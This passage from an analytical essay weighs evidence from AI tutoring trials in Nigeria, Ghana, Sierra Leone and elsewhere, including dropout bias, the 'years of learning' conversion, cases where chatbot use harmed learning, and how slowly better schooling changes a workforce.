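Pupils with better earlier marks and those from richer homes gained more. Girls seemed to gain more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues warn that a girls' school with low initial scores may explain this. For many poorer pupils, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer.

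The main weakness is again dropout. Only 64% of the pupils with places and 50% of the control group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues report that the benefit remains positive under a standard correction, which removes top scorers from the group with less dropout to give a worst case. But by a rough calculation, evening out the dropout would mean removing the top 22% of the pupils with places, which would lower their average by about 0.38 standard deviations, more than the whole benefit, if scores follow a bell curve. The published correction may have used extra information about the pupils to narrow the range. The result also depends heavily on the largest school, without which the benefit falls to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced all its results from the data, but that can't show how the missing pupils would have scored.

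### Why "years of learning" can mislead

Researchers report these results in standard deviations to compare different tests. On a test where about two-thirds of pupils score between 40 and 60, the standard deviation is about 10 points, so a gain of 0.31 standard deviations is about 3 points. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

That sounds modest, so researchers often convert it into years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the conversion to a World Bank estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy in a school year. The Nigerian gain of 0.24 equals 1.6 years of schooling at the low end of that range, close to the year and a half that De Simone and colleagues report, but only 1.1 years at the high end.

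The conversion also makes a programme look more effective where pupils normally learn less in a year. If pupils learned only 0.05 standard deviations in a normal year, the same 18 hours with a chatbot would count as almost five years of school, even though those pupils would not have learned five years' worth of science, history and mathematics. The tests also came soon after the lessons, and pupils usually forget some of what they learn.

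Projecting a short trial's results over a longer period is riskier still. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of the programme could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations if each extra session adds as much as the last. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, human tutoring raises scores by about 0.5 standard deviations on average. Pairs of pupils sharing a chatbot seem unlikely to gain more than twice as much.

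### Larger trials

The best African trial so far took place in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026) studied 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. They randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils used a mode that guides them with questions, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Unlike the pupils in Nigeria, the pupils using Gemini spent no extra time in class.

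| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Planned time with AI | 1 hour a week between February and August | 18 hours over six weeks | 12 hours over eight weeks |
| Extra lesson or practice time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pupils who took the final test | 477 | 759 | 1,637 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The similar gain in Sierra Leone suggests that extra time doesn't explain all of the gains in the other two trials. The size of the Sierra Leone gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google also has an interest in a good result, although it registered its plans in advance and paid an outside organisation to run the tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists complete data for 1,423 pupils, about four-fifths of those who enrolled.

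Stronger pupils gained much more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for one who started equally far below. The researchers suspect that weak reading, motivation and digital skills held the weaker pupils back. This seriously weakens the idea that AI can make up for poor schooling, because the pupils who most need help seem to benefit least. None of the three trials tested whether AI can teach a child who can't yet read.

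Results elsewhere are generally smaller. The World Bank reports an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from a review of six studies in five countries, including the Ghanaian and Nigerian trials. That would move an average pupil only from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The Bank warns that this estimate may be too high, because small studies are more likely to be published if their results are good. Khan Academy, a non-profit that makes an AI tutor, reports a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools. It says that studies of ordinary mathematics software have found gains of 0.05 to 0.20, so the AI may have added little to the practice exercises.

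AI tutors may be useful in places with few teachers even if they don't match human tutors. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) found in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors. But a human tutor checked every message before the AI sent it, so a school copying this arrangement would still need skilled staff.

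Helping teachers directly would need far fewer devices. The World Bank reports that essay-marking software in Brazil gave teachers more time to discuss writing with pupils, whose results in a university entrance exam improved. In Bogotá, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales found early mathematics gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations when teachers planned lessons with AI, but the researchers had not yet collected their final data.

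Any of these programmes could become less effective as it expands. VoxDev's *Using edtech in the classroom* notes that teachers often make little use of learning software when nobody is checking, especially if classes share devices or the timetable has no time for it. A national programme in Nigeria would also have to include schools without computer labs. AEA RCT Registry's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* describes a further trial of Gemini in Indian science classes, due to end in February 2027.

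### When pupils learn less with AI

AI can also help pupils avoid the work they would learn from. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied mathematics lessons at a Turkish secondary school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI.

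The study's original abstract, reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving one. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils given hints largely avoided this harm but did no better in the exam than that group. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, adds that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

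The World Bank describes a study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 that found a similar pattern in ordinary homework. In the six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks rose by 18% while their monthly exam marks fell by 20%. Exam marks fell less among pupils who kept spending as much time on homework as before. The pupils in the study chose when to start using AI, so some may already have been losing interest in school.

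The tutors that helped usually made pupils work out the answers themselves. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions. Teachers there and in Nigeria also supervised the sessions and linked them to the curriculum. But the Turkish results show that withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning, and an ordinary chatbot didn't harm learning in an American experiment.

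In that experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who could use any AI tool scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Most asked the chatbot to explain things. The gains faded for the 9% of AI users who mainly had it write for them, though this group was very small. The students knew that their payment depended on the tests, whereas a teenager with homework due tomorrow has more reason to let the chatbot finish it.

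Unsupervised use also spreads much more easily than a good programme, because pupils can use a free chatbot on their phones without trained teachers or a timetable. In the Chinese study, the share of pupils who said they used AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in 2025. AI could therefore reduce how much pupils learn in some countries before supervised tutoring has had time to increase it.

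### How long better schooling takes to reach the workforce

Even a very successful reform changes a workforce slowly, because most workers have already left school. In a hypothetical country, new entrants make up 2.5% of the workforce each year and replace an equal number of older people who retire. If better teaching raises new entrants' test scores by 30 points, then after ten years they make up 25% of the workforce, and the average worker's score has risen by 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 points.

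The average rises faster in a younger country. If entrants make up 4.5% of the workforce each year and the workforce grows by 3% a year, after ten years there are 134 workers for every 100 at the start. About 52 of those 134, or 38%, had the better schooling, which raises the average by 11.5 points.

| Years since the first better-taught pupils started work | Rise in average score, older country | Rise in average score, younger country |
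|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 20.1 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 26.5 |

The real wait is longer because pupils have to finish school first. If people start work at 18, a programme for 15-year-olds would take three years to begin affecting the workforce, and one for six-year-olds would take twelve. The assumed gain of 30 points is also generous. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points, it is about as large as the Nigerian gain on the whole test, and it would have to last into adulthood. With the World Bank's average of 0.12 standard deviations, the rise after ten years would be 3 points in the older country and 4.6 in the younger one.

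AI changes much faster than schooling. During the nine-week trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model that pupils were using with a newer one. A child who started school when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now about ten and won't start work until the mid-2030s. Schools therefore can't prepare pupils for particular AI tools, though reading and arithmetic are likely to remain useful. For the next decade, countries will have to use AI mostly with the workers they already have, which supports the schooling argument. But AI tools may come to require less skill, for instance if voice services improve, and that could happen long before schools get better.

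### Teaching adults

Training adults avoids much of the delay of waiting for schoolchildren to grow up. In the older country, three-quarters of the people who will be working in ten years are already at work. If training raised the scores of half of them by 10 points, the average would rise by 3.75 points, half the gain from the school reform.

Evidence on whether adults learn lasting skills from AI is mixed. In one study that Contractor and Reyes review, less-educated adults improved with AI and kept some of that improvement on a later task without it. In another, senior patent lawyers' unaided work improved after they used AI to draft documents, but junior lawyers' did not. Software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test. Short courses for business owners have had some success, but the participants already had a fair amount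 of education.

Money is another obstacle. The World Bank finds that employers or the learners themselves pay for most mid-career training. A market trader has no employer to pay for a course, and may lose a day's income by attending one. Many adults would also need to learn to read first. More than 40% of women aged 25 to 64 in sub-Saharan Africa can't read, so they can't use a tutor that works by text message. A spoken tutor might help them, but it would need to work well in their own languages, and researchers would have to test whether it taught them to read or only read things out for them.
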